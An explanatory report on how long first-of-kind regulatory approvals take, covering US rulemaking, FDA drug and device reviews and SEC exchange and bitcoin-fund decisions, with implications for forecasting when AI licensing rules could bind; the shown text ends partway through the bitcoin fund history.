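# How long first-of-kind regulatory approvals take, and what that implies for AI rules

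## What is being timed and how a base rate helps

A first-of-kind approval is a regulator's first decision on a type of product, firm or activity. Examples are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision on the first gene therapy and the Securities and Exchange Commission decision on the first fund holding bitcoin. For later applications of the same type (follow-on cases), the agency can reuse its earlier reasoning, forms and tests. Sometimes a government has no licensing office or rules for the activity and must create both before anyone can apply.

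Governments may have to make first-of-kind approvals for artificial intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for a regime like the FDA's, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists later proposals for licensing AI models, their deployment or the datacenters that train them. Other proposals would have outside auditors check developers' safety measures, or would require compute reporting, in which companies report large training runs and the computing clusters able to perform them. Anyone who forecasts when such requirements could become binding needs a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something has happened in similar past cases. But the same case can give several approval times, depending on which part of the process one times.

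### A decision, a rule and a system

People confuse several durations, and the shortest is usually the time it takes to make one decision under existing rules. For example, a company applies to the FDA for approval of a new drug, and the agency reviews the application and decides. The law, the forms and the reviewers are already in place, and only the product is new.

Writing a rule is different work. Agency staff have to decide what the duty is and whom it covers, publish a draft, answer objections and often defend the result in court. A licensing or audit system needs such rules, along with trained staff, accepted tests, a way to file, and the power to find out who has not filed. Bank supervision gives an idea of the scale. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, count over 60,000 bank examiners across US government agencies in May 2022. Private auditors would reduce the government's work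 but add a step. Under some US bills, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI developers' safety measures, and it would have to do so before they could examine any developer.

An AI licensing regime would need a rule, a system and a decision, in that order. After a legislature passes the statute, an agency writes the rule, which might set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation (such as 10^26 operations) above which a model is covered. The agency then hires reviewers and chooses tests, though it can start recruiting while it drafts the rule. Finally, a developer files the first application and waits for a decision. The length of a drug review covers only this last step, so using it to forecast the whole chain gives a date that is far too early. The decades over which drug regulation matured are far too long an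 estimate for a single reporting rule.

### How a rule comes to bind

Rulemaking is how an agency writes binding rules. In the United States it usually follows the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure, described in the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The agency needs authority from a statute to write a rule. If its draft proposal is "significant" (large economic effects, or important policy issues), the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House's regulatory reviewer, can examine it. The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone. Afterwards it may finish the rule, abandon it, or publish a supplemental proposal if the comments persuade it to make major changes. OIRA also looks at the final draft, and a small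 firm affected by the rule can still ask OIRA for a meeting at that stage, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024).

Few of these steps have a fixed length. The Act sets no minimum comment period. An executive order recommends at least 60 days, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) explains, and agencies usually allow 30 to 60, though a complex rule may get 180 or more. OIRA generally finishes its review within 90 days and can extend it once by 30. A final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule. A 90-day review of the proposal, 60 days of comments, a 90-day review of the final draft and a 60-day wait add up to 300 days, or about ten months, not counting time to draft the rule or read the comments. The Congressional Research Service, in *Agency Delay* (2018), put the average rulemaking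 at one to two years, varying widely by agency and rule.

An agency with "good cause", such as an emergency, can act more quickly by skipping the proposal and issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and takes comments afterwards. Agencies sometimes cite a looming deadline as good cause. Courts have accepted this when the deadline was very tight and the statute complicated, but a deadline alone is not enough. Compute reporting would require an extra step, because an agency that wants the public to supply information must estimate the paperwork burden and get OIRA's permission. The reporting part of a rule can lag behind the rest while the agency waits for that permission.

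A statutory deadline is a date by which a law tells an agency to act. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in ships' tanks. Such a deadline binds only the agency, and it is a weak guide to when the rule will appear. Sylvester (2024) reports that federal agencies missed over 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, more than half of those Congress had set. Deadlines do seem to speed up rules, by a few months on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Delay harms firms as well as the public, since companies have to plan around a decision they cannot predict. A federal appeals court wrote in 1980 that delay can deprive regulated firms, their competitors and the public of rights and economic opportunities (quoted in Wu, 2025).

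Congress can avoid the wait for an agency rule by writing a self-executing duty, which the statute itself imposes from a stated date. For example, a law could say that from next January 1, any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold must publish a safety plan. A forecaster can take that date from the statute, subject to the chance that the legislature postpones it. A "hammer" provision combines a deadline for the agency with a self-executing duty that applies if the agency misses it. In 1984, Congress ordered rules for certain methods of disposing of hazardous waste and provided that the law would ban those methods outright if the rules were late. Hammers hurry agencies more reliably than plain deadlines do, though one case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that staff neglected other duties and rushed the science.

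A finished rule can have two dates. It takes legal effect on its effective date, and regulated firms must do what it requires by its compliance date. The Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018) ties the effective date to the text of the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government keeps its rules in force, and the compliance date to the person who must comply. Every rule that amends the Code has an effective date, but a separate compliance date is optional. Most final rules at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) take effect 30 days after publication, but the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* also has a heading for rules with no effective date yet, such as those that must wait for guidance.

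The gap can be large. The FDA's *Uniform Compliance Date for Food Labeling Regulations* (2024) sets January 1, 2028 as the compliance date for labeling rules that the agency publishes in 2025 or 2026. Food companies therefore get almost three years to adapt to a rule published in January 2025 but just over one year for a rule published in December 2026. Timing only the effective dates would miss this difference.

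### Where the clock starts and stops

The right start and end points for timing an approval or a new law depend on the question. For a single application, timing can start at first contact with the regulator, often a private meeting; at formal filing; or at acceptance, when the agency agrees that the file is complete enough to review. For a new law, it can start when someone proposes the bill or when the legislature enacts it. Timing can stop at the agency's decision, the effective date, the compliance date, the first license, or the first penalty for a violation.

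| Question | Start | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the agency work on a complete application? | Acceptance of the filing | Decision |
| How long does the applicant wait in all? | First contact, or formal filing if the first contact left no public trace | Decision |
| How long until a new statute produces a rule in force? | Enactment | Effective date of the rule |
| How long until a bill becomes a duty that firms must meet? | Proposal of the law | Compliance date |
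| How long does a new licensing system take to start working? | Enactment | First license issued |
| How long until disobedience costs a firm something? | Enactment | First enforcement |

How long a law appears to take can depend heavily on whether a forecaster counts to the first compliance deadline or to enforcement. For REAL ID, the 2005 US law on minimum standards for identity cards, the first deadline fell about three years after passage. When Sylvester wrote in 2024, the government planned to start rejecting non-compliant cards on May 7, 2025, almost 20 years after passage.

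Filing and decision dates are the easiest to find, but they leave out the work before filing and after the decision. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost in drug regulation lies in the experiments before the decision, so a count that begins at filing misses most of what a developer goes through. Companies also committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and had completed 26 of them five years later.

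A count can also go wrong when its start and stop are right, because the review clock, the time counted against the regulator, may stop while the applicant answers questions. For example, an agency with 180 days for a review might send a list of questions on day 100, wait eight months for the reply, and decide on day 180 of its own count. It has met its target, but about fourteen months have passed on the calendar. Someone forecasting when a product or a rule will arrive needs the calendar time, though clock time is the better measure of how hard the agency worked.

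Resubmissions also shorten the recorded approval time. If a regulator refuses a firm's first application and approves its second in six months, a table of successful applications shows six months, even if the firm first applied years earlier. The standard example is the US bitcoin funds, which were approved over ten years after the first application but less than a year after some of the successful ones.

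A table of approvals leaves out withdrawals, bills that fail, and reviews that an agency stops working on without announcing it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department began a review of its environmental procedures for offshore drilling in October 2011, then took no further action. More than six years later, a court held that it could not compel the department to finish. A list of completed reviews would omit this one and make the department look faster than it was. Statistical methods exist for including unfinished cases like this, for which only a minimum duration is known.

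### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people forecast mainly from the particulars of the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later called forecasting from the particulars the inside view and forecasting from the record the outside view. Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members, including a curriculum expert, estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished about eight years later.

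Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class (past cases similar enough to supply a base rate), works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. In 2004 consultants applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of about £255 million. Based on past rail projects, the budget would have to be 57 percent higher, or roughly £400 million, to have an 80 percent chance of covering the final cost.

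First-of-kind approvals can be grouped into a class because in each one a regulator had no precedent to follow, even though the products differ. It is less clear which of these approvals to compare with AI. Drugs, stock exchanges, aircraft and reactors give different answers, AI resembles each of them only in part, and there is no formula for choosing among them. Using a base rate is still valuable because it makes the choice visible, so that others can dispute it.

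Durations also need careful averaging, because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose five approvals took 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 12 years. The mean is 3.9 years, longer than four of the five, while the median, or middle value, is 2. If the 12-year case were still pending, the mean could not yet be calculated, but the median would still be 2. The median alone doesn't show that one case took 12 years, so a forecast should also give a range, because a government that plans for two years has a real chance of waiting far longer.

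The median time for a chain of stages is generally not the sum of the stages' medians. Take two independent stages, each with a 60 percent chance of lasting one year and a 40 percent chance of lasting five. Each has a median of one year, but the median for the pair is six years, because the chance that both go quickly is only 36 percent. Means do add (2.6 and 2.6 make 5.2), but the total here can only be two, six or ten years. To forecast a sequence of statute, rule and licensing office, the forecaster has to combine the whole distributions.

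### What earlier work took from other regulators

Most comparisons between AI and other regulated fields began with an analogy that somebody found persuasive. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to be more systematic by scoring US federal agencies on features that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. The five measures were restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in each agency's regulations, the share of staff with doctorates, large fines on S&P 500 companies, terms that signal attention to risk, and terms that signal attention to uncertainty. They dropped a sixth measure, for rare but catastrophic risks, because it gave no valid results.

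The Environmental Protection Agency ranked far ahead of the others, scoring 1 on a combined scale where the Federal Reserve scored 0.54 and the average agency 0.03. Financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA and the federal office for commercial space launches also ranked in the top five percent. The measures are crude. For example, the FDA scored zero on uncertainty because its regulations don't contain the chosen terms, even though much of its work is weighing uncertain trial results. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the ranking only as a way to pick case studies.

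None of their variables measures time. Their method would also need to change before it could supply a base rate, because they deliberately looked for extreme agencies. That is sensible for finding instructive examples, but if heavily regulated fields are also slow, a reference class made of the top scorers would overstate how long AI rules will take.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, asked instead whether FDA-style regulation suits AI at all. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defined approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must experiment with a product before marketing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. His later paper with Ezell, for an AI ethics conference, widened the definition to testing before any "subsequent activities", which could cover a large training run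 as well as a release.

The two papers argue that such regimes rest on conditions that AI does not yet meet. Drug regulators can identify the regulated unit (a molecule), its developer, and the harms to test for. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. The answer also affects timing, because it determines whether a regulator faces one first-of-kind case and a few follow-ons or a very large number of applications. Carpenter considered the reply that testing AI resembles bank stress tests and so does not need large samples of identical products, but knew of no financial regulator that made a stress test a condition for releasing a product.

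Carpenter and Ezell allow that these conditions could develop, and the history of drug regulation offers some support. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect and remove products but not block new ones. Later laws added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. They write that drug approval took "the better part of a century" to evolve, and device approval at least half a century.

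These figures, like the decades or the century that the paper gives for fields such as antitrust and consumer product safety, describe how long a regime took to mature, which is a poor guide to when it first bound anyone. The 1902 law on vaccines and other biological products already required something like approval before sale, so Congress could create an early veto when it wanted one. Neither Carpenter and Ezell nor the IAPS search measured the time to a first decision or first license. Their work can help a forecaster choose which fields to look at, but the dates still have to be collected case by case.

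## Drugs and medical devices

Few regulators have tracked the speed of their own decisions for as long, or as publicly, as the FDA. Since the early 1990s, drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for decisions by a target date, and each year the FDA reports to Congress on how often it met those dates. But a new drug is only partly a first-of-kind case, because little besides the molecule is unfamiliar.

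### The user-fee clock

Congress created the arrangement in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 and renews it every five years. The current terms run through fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. The FDA commits to act on 90 percent of each type of application by a goal date, and its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 explains how the agency counts.

The FDA has 60 days after receiving an application to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If the drug contains an active ingredient the agency has never approved, the review clock starts only after those 60 days. The FDA then aims to finish in six months for a priority review, which it gives to drugs that would be a significant improvement for a serious condition, and ten months for a standard one. The company therefore waits about eight or twelve months from the day it applies. For a new version of an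 ingredient already on the market, the clock starts on receipt, so the wait is two months shorter.

The FDA can meet the goal without approving the application, by sending a complete response letter that explains why it cannot approve it as it stands. If the company fixes the problems and resubmits, the FDA has a new goal of two or six months, depending on how much there is to review. If a company gets such a letter after eight months, spends ten months on another study and wins approval six months after resubmitting, it has waited two years, even though the FDA met both goals.

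The FDA also publishes the median total time from receipt to first approval, which is closer to the applicant's experience because it includes the company's own time between review cycles. For fiscal 2025, the estimate is 8 months for priority applications and 12 for standard ones, equal to the goal plus the 60-day filing period. The standard median had risen to 15 months in fiscal 2023, but this did not become a trend. The FDA attributes the increase partly to a higher share of applications with new ingredients that year, many of which also had three-month extensions.

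The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of about 47, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). It met the goal date for 44 of them (96 percent) and approved 39 (85 percent) in the first review cycle. It classed 20 as first-in-class, meaning they work by a different mechanism from existing treatments.

The first-in-class drugs are the closest match in these figures to first-of-kind approvals, and they seem to have fared no worse than the others. At least 17 of the 20 are on the agency's list of first-cycle approvals, the same 85 percent as for the whole group. But the comparison covers only approved drugs. The FDA also sent 19 complete response letters for 18 novel drugs in 2025, and it does not give the share of those with new mechanisms. First-cycle approval is also less common across all new drug applications than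 among the year's novel drugs, with preliminary rates of 76 percent for priority reviews and 68 percent for standard reviews of applications filed in fiscal 2024.

The FDA's record on review goals showed slight signs of slipping in 2025. The agency met all ten goals for applications received in fiscal 2024, but as of September 30, 2025, it was meeting only eight of ten for fiscal 2025. It was missing each of the other two because of one late decision in a group of six or seven. The count was also early, since the agency had decided only 4 of that year's 30 standard applications for new ingredients and biologics.

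The FDA fell further behind on meetings with developers than on reviews. It aims to hold 90 percent of one common type of meeting, which includes the one before a company files, within 60 days of the request, and it held 83 percent on time. For a company with an unfamiliar product, a late meeting can matter more than a late decision, because the company learns at the meeting what evidence the FDA will accept. The agency was missing 7 of its 31 procedural goals for fiscal 2025, about the same as the year before, when it missed 7 of 32. The fiscal 2026 report will include final figures for fiscal 2025.

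The FDA has started a pilot program, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Its first action let a company relaunch a long-established antibiotic, so it is weak evidence of how fast the agency can review something new.

### The years before the clock starts

Regulatory review is the short last stage of drug development. It follows laboratory and animal studies and then, usually, three phases of trials in people. The first phase tests safety in perhaps 20 to 80 people, the second looks for signs of effectiveness in up to a few hundred, and the third tries to confirm effectiveness in hundreds to about 3,000. The time from the first human trial to approval is commonly about a decade, so a review of eight to twelve months is roughly the final tenth.

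The FDA works on drugs throughout those years, but review times don't include that work. In 2025 its drug center received over 3,000 requests to begin testing drugs in people, about 12,300 trial protocols and more than 4,500 requests for meetings. Several of its fast routes save time mainly at this stage. The breakthrough therapy program, launched in 2012, gives promising drugs for serious conditions intensive advice from senior FDA staff while trials are still under way. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes research finding that the program shortened the time to market without weakening safety. A third of the novel drugs approved in 2025 had the breakthrough designation.

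Eleven of the 46 drugs used accelerated approval, which changes the evidence required before approval. The FDA accepts an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must confirm the benefit in studies after approval. The drug arrives sooner because some of the testing is postponed, which a table of approval dates would not show.

### First drugs go faster, first devices slower

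Two statistical studies have asked directly whether being first costs an applicant time at the FDA, and their answers point in opposite directions.

The FDA has tended to approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and that the FDA later approved. They used duration analysis, which models how long something takes to happen, to relate each drug's approval time to its order of entry for its disease. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected approval time.

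The second drug for a disease waits only about a week longer for approval than the first, and the difference grows to months only in crowded markets. This tendency for later drugs to wait longer strengthened after the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness, and the 1992 user-fee law did not change it. Characteristics of the disease explained more of the pattern than characteristics of the firm. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues took this to suggest that patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth.

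The pattern is reversed for devices. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, examined 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, such as drug-eluting stents (small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine), and the sample covered 249 codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first follow-on device whose maker applied after the first was approved, so the second firm could learn from a finished case. The comparison adjusted for medical specialty, firm, year, expedited status and the firm's previous approvals.

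The pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review. The 34 percent is a coefficient on the logarithm of approval time, so the exact increase, for anyone using it as a multiplier, is about 40 percent. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), has the same headline figures. Only the first entrant in each code faced this delay. When Stern dropped those devices from the sample, order of entry no longer predicted approval time.

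Stern ran the same analysis on 693 drugs and reproduced the earlier result, so differences in method do not explain the disagreement. Approval times rose about 2 percent with each later position in the order. The first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 for all drugs in the sample. The first device in a code took 21.5 months, compared with 18.1 for all devices.

Stern attributes the difference to how settled the rules are. Nearly all drugs are pills, injections or something similar, and their makers know that the FDA expects randomized trials in three phases. Devices range from breast implants to defibrillators, and the regulations accept several kinds of trial, so neither the firm nor the reviewer may know at the outset what evidence will be enough. They typically go through at least two rounds of questions and answers before a decision.

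The 7.2-month delay is expensive, equal to about 16 percent of the 3.8 years that a pioneer had the market to itself on average. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers. That is what one would expect if they can least afford to go first, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

### Unfamiliar technology or unclear paperwork

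Approval of a first device might be slow because reviewers don't understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what the application should contain. Stern tried to separate these explanations. The FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a variation on a device it knows well. It did this in 1997 for implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, because their design had changed. The first device in such a code counts as new even though its technology is familiar.

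Stern grouped heart devices into eight functional categories, such as stents, pacemakers and catheters, each with several codes. Being first in a code was still associated with a delay of 5.3 to 7.2 months. Stern detected no additional delay for the first device in a whole category, even though such a device was truly new to the reviewers.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The eight categories include only eight technological pioneers, and the margin of error on their estimated effect is roughly eleven months either way. The data are consistent with technical novelty having no effect, but also with it delaying approval by much of a year.

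The second test concerned guidance, the documents in which the FDA states what evidence it expects for a type of product. Drug-eluting stents first went to the agency in 2002, but it didn't publish guidance on them until 2008, after it had approved four. Stern compared approval times before and after the FDA published four such documents, which covered nine codes of heart devices.

| Device type | Guidance published | Average approval before (months) | Average approval after (months) |
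|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

These are raw averages from 64 devices, only 15 of which were submitted after the guidance. The FDA chose which devices to issue guidance for, so Stern also matched each one with two similar heart devices that never got guidance. In the most cautious estimate, approval took 6.1 months less with guidance, a 41 percent reduction.

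Two things may inflate that number. First, the agency wrote the guidance after several approvals, when its reviewers already knew more, and matching can only partly correct for this. Second, some slow approvals may be missing from the post-guidance group. All of that group's applications date from 2008 or later, and the main sample stopped at 2007 because only the quick approvals among recent filings would have shown up yet. The direction of the effect is still believable, and it agrees with the drug results, since drug makers have had something like standing guidance for decades.

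### Three first cases

A first case can go very differently from the average. Each of the three below involved something the FDA had never handled before. Readers who need exact dates should check them against the agency's decision documents.

| Product | Early milestone | Complete filing | FDA decision | Filing to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquAdvantage salmon | File opened 1995 | In stages | November 19, 2015 | About 20 years from opening the file |
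| IDx-DR | Company founded 2010 | January 12, 2018 | April 11, 2018 | 89 days |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, emergency use | Main trial began July 2020 | November 20, 2020 | December 11, 2020 | 21 days |
| Moderna vaccine, emergency use | Main trial began July 2020 | November 30, 2020 | December 18, 2020 | 18 days |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, full approval | Main trial began July 2020 | May 18, 2021 | August 23, 2021 | 97 days |

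AquaBounty's salmon was the first genetically engineered animal the FDA approved as food. The company had given an Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species, so that it reached market size in about half the usual time. No law had been written with such an animal in mind, and the agency ended up regulating the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug. It did not publish guidance on reviewing engineered animals until January 2009, fourteen years after the company opened its file. An advisory committee discussed the fish in September 2010, and approval took another five years.

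Americans still couldn't buy the fish after it was approved. Congress told the FDA to keep it out until the agency had dealt with labeling, and an import ban lasted from January 2016 to March 2019. In November 2020 a federal court ordered the agency to redo part of its environmental analysis but left the approval in place. U.S. sales began in 2021. Depending on which dates are used, the case took almost seven years from guidance to approval, 20 years from first file to approval, or 26 years from first file to first sale. AquaBounty spent some of that time producing its own data, but the dates alone don't show how much.

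The FDA took 89 days to decide on IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic it allowed on the market. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The agency used its De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predecessor.

Before that, the company had spent years discussing with the FDA how to test such a system. By the time it filed, it had run a trial of 900 patients in primary care clinics against accuracy targets set in advance. The system correctly identified 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those without it. In Stern's terms, the two sides had settled the content of the application before the review began. The decision also defined a new device type with stated requirements, and in August 2020 a rival retinal system, EyeArt,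 won clearance through the shorter route for products similar to one already on sale.

The first COVID-19 vaccines, which were also the first messenger RNA vaccines to reach the public, went faster still. Messenger RNA is a set of genetic instructions that cells use to make a protein. The FDA first granted the vaccines emergency use authorizations, which it can issue in a declared emergency on less evidence than a normal license requires. Each review took about three weeks. The agency had published its expectations while the trials were being planned or run, asking in June 2020 for a vaccine at least 50 percent effective and in October for about two months of safety follow-up on half the participants. Developers overlapped trial phases that normally run in sequence, and the US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Full approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech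 vaccine came about eight months after its authorization. The FDA took 97 days from the completed application, well within its normal goal for priority reviews.

The diagnostic and the vaccines both took less time from filing to approval than an ordinary drug review. But the diagnostic took most of a decade from first contact with the regulator, and only the vaccines were quick by that measure. The salmon was slow by any measure.

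### Where the record helps and where it misleads

FDA figures are a good guide to how long an agency with trained staff, settled forms and fees tied to a deadline takes to decide on a complete application. A forecaster can estimate eight to twelve months for that stage with some confidence, and add six or seven months for a first-of-kind product with no written evidence requirements. The first applicants to a new AI licensing office would probably resemble makers of first-of-kind medical devices more than drug companies.

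Fees alone do not guarantee faster reviews. Congress set up a similar system for medical devices, and according to the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act*, review times for high-risk devices fell about 8 percent a year from 1991 to 2002, before the fees. Approval times rose slightly afterwards. This comparison can't show that the fees caused the slowdown, because the devices and the agency's workload were changing too. But it is a reason not to assume that any agency with a fee and a deadline will perform like the FDA's drug center.

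The bigger problem is that most of these durations come from products that were eventually approved, including Stern's devices and the 1,080 drugs in the 2010 study. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tried to include unapproved drugs in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* They found that 37 percent of 867 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 had not been approved by September 2000, because the FDA had turned them down, the company had withdrawn them, or the review was still open. A refusal was rarely final, since a company could resubmit, sometimes immediately.

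Leaving out unapproved drugs changes comparisons as well as averages. Carpenter and colleagues found that large firms' known advantage in approval time was bigger when they counted unapproved drugs. Nobody has done the same check for Stern's device pioneers. If pioneers gave up more often than followers, the true delay from going first is longer than 7.2 months.

Researchers have had trouble finding products that never won approval because the law forbade the FDA even to acknowledge a pending drug application. Since September 2025 the agency has published its complete response letters, so outsiders can now see some refusals as they happen. But products that a company drops during trials, before filing, still don't appear in the review statistics.

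## New stock exchanges and exchange-traded products

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes applications for new exchanges and new kinds of listed fund while it is considering them, along with refusals and withdrawals. Failed first attempts are therefore easy to find, though they are hard to find in drug records. Congress has also set deadlines for these decisions, which the SEC has limited room to extend.

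### The two clocks

A company that wants to open a stock exchange must register it with the SEC by filing a Form 1, which describes the exchange's rulebook, owners, board and trading system. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC must approve the exchange if it finds that the exchange can comply with the law and make its members comply. An existing exchange that wants to do something new, such as list an unfamiliar kind of fund, files a proposed rule change instead. Some routine changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but other changes need approval.

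| | Registration of a new exchange | Exchange rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Count starts | Notice in the Federal Register | Notice in the Federal Register |
| SEC must approve or open proceedings | Within 90 days | Within 45 days, or 90 if extended |
| SEC must decide after proceedings | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Further extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest count without the applicant's consent | 270 days | 240 days |

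Proceedings are a formal stage in which the SEC asks for more comments on whether to refuse an application. To extend them for a new exchange, the SEC must find good cause and publish its reasons, as it did for the exchange 24X (SEC, 2024). If the SEC misses the deadline on a rule change, the law treats the change as approved. An applicant can agree to wait longer, and the SEC may refuse one that insists on the deadline.

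The count leaves out the time between filing and notice, which was 27 days for the Long-Term Stock Exchange in 2018 and 69 days for the Texas Stock Exchange in 2025. The Texas exchange amended its application during that time.

Withdrawing and refiling restarts the count. 24X, which wanted to trade shares almost around the clock, applied on March 25, 2022. The SEC published notice that June, opened proceedings in September and extended them in November. 24X withdrew its application on February 16, 2023, according to the SEC's *24X National Exchange LLC; Notice of Withdrawal of Application for Registration* (2023), about two weeks before the 270 days ran out. It applied again almost a year later, and the SEC approved it on day 268 of the new count, two years and eight months after the first application.

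### Four exchanges with something new

The last column of this table counts from the Federal Register notice, as the statute does.

| Exchange | New feature | Filed | Approved | Trading began | Filing to approval | Days on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | Deliberate delay on orders | Aug 21, 2015 | June 17, 2016 | August 2016 | 301 days | 269 |
| Long-Term Stock Exchange | Long-term policies for listed companies | Nov 9, 2018 | May 10, 2019 | September 2020 | 182 days | 155 |
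| 24X | Overnight trading | Feb 6, 2024 (first attempt Mar 25, 2022) | Nov 27, 2024 | October 2025 by day, Dec 6, 2026 overnight | 295 days | 268 |
| Texas Stock Exchange | Trading and listings together from the start | Jan 31, 2025 | Sept 30, 2025 | July 10, 2026 | 242 days | 173 |

IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. US rules generally stop a trading venue from filling an order at a worse price than one that another exchange is quoting automatically, but it was unclear whether venues had to honor a slightly delayed price. The SEC therefore had to interpret its own rule before it could approve the exchange. It proposed an interpretation in March 2016, on the day it opened proceedings on IEX. In June it adopted a final version, which requires venues to honor prices subject to a small delay, and approved IEX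 the same day.

The application was contentious as well as new. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016) records 474 comments and five amendments. In one amendment, IEX redesigned how it sent orders to other exchanges, after many commenters had objected.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange's application drew one comment letter. The exchange agreed in advance to give the SEC extra time, and the SEC approved the registration without opening proceedings. But that decision didn't cover the exchange's most distinctive rule, which requires listed companies to publish policies on matters such as long-term strategy. The exchange filed that rule separately in June 2019, after registration, and the SEC approved it 57 days later. Because the rule was filed separately, the registration itself was fairly ordinary.

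The Texas exchange was also close to a follow-on case. Venable's *Texas Stock Exchange Opens for Trading* (2026) calls it the first exchange in over two decades to win approval and open with trading, company listings and fund listings combined, but established exchanges already did all three. When a commenter complained that the exchange offered nothing new to a crowded market, the SEC replied that the law does not require a new exchange to be novel. The SEC could also reuse much of its earlier reasoning. Its *In the Matter of the Application of Texas Stock Exchange LLC* (2025) cites ten earlier approvals to justify one point, that members should choose at least a fifth of the directors.

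The SEC used almost all of its 270 days to decide on IEX and 24X, whose new features raised questions for the whole market. It decided on the Long-Term exchange in 155 days and the Texas exchange in 173, about three and a half months faster. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the deadline probably made the gap smaller, because the SEC could not have taken much longer over IEX or 24X without refusing them or getting their consent.

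Ordinary registrations are not much faster than the Texas one. MEMX, a conventional exchange backed by large trading firms, applied in September 2019 and was approved about eight months later, in May 2020. Registrations have also become more common. The SEC approved at least five exchanges between July 2024 and September 2025, including 24X and Texas. But Nasdaq, which applied in 2001 to turn its existing dealer market into a registered exchange, had to wait until January 2006 for approval.

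New exchanges take months to open after regulators approve them. IEX took only about two months because it already ran a similar private trading venue. The Texas Stock Exchange took nine months and the Long-Term Stock Exchange about sixteen.

### The spot bitcoin fund

An exchange-traded product is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A spot bitcoin fund holds bitcoin itself, while a bitcoin futures fund holds contracts on its future price. A spot fund needed two permissions from the SEC. The exchange needed a rule change to list it, and the issuer had to register the shares under a separate law, the Securities Act of 1933.

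Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss filed to register the first spot bitcoin exchange-traded fund on July 1, 2013. No exchange proposed the rule change needed to list it until June 30, 2016, so for three years the SEC had no deadline to decide. SEC staff refused the proposal on March 10, 2017, 239 days after the agency published notice of it. The exchange asked the commissioners to review the decision, and they also refused the proposal in July 2018.

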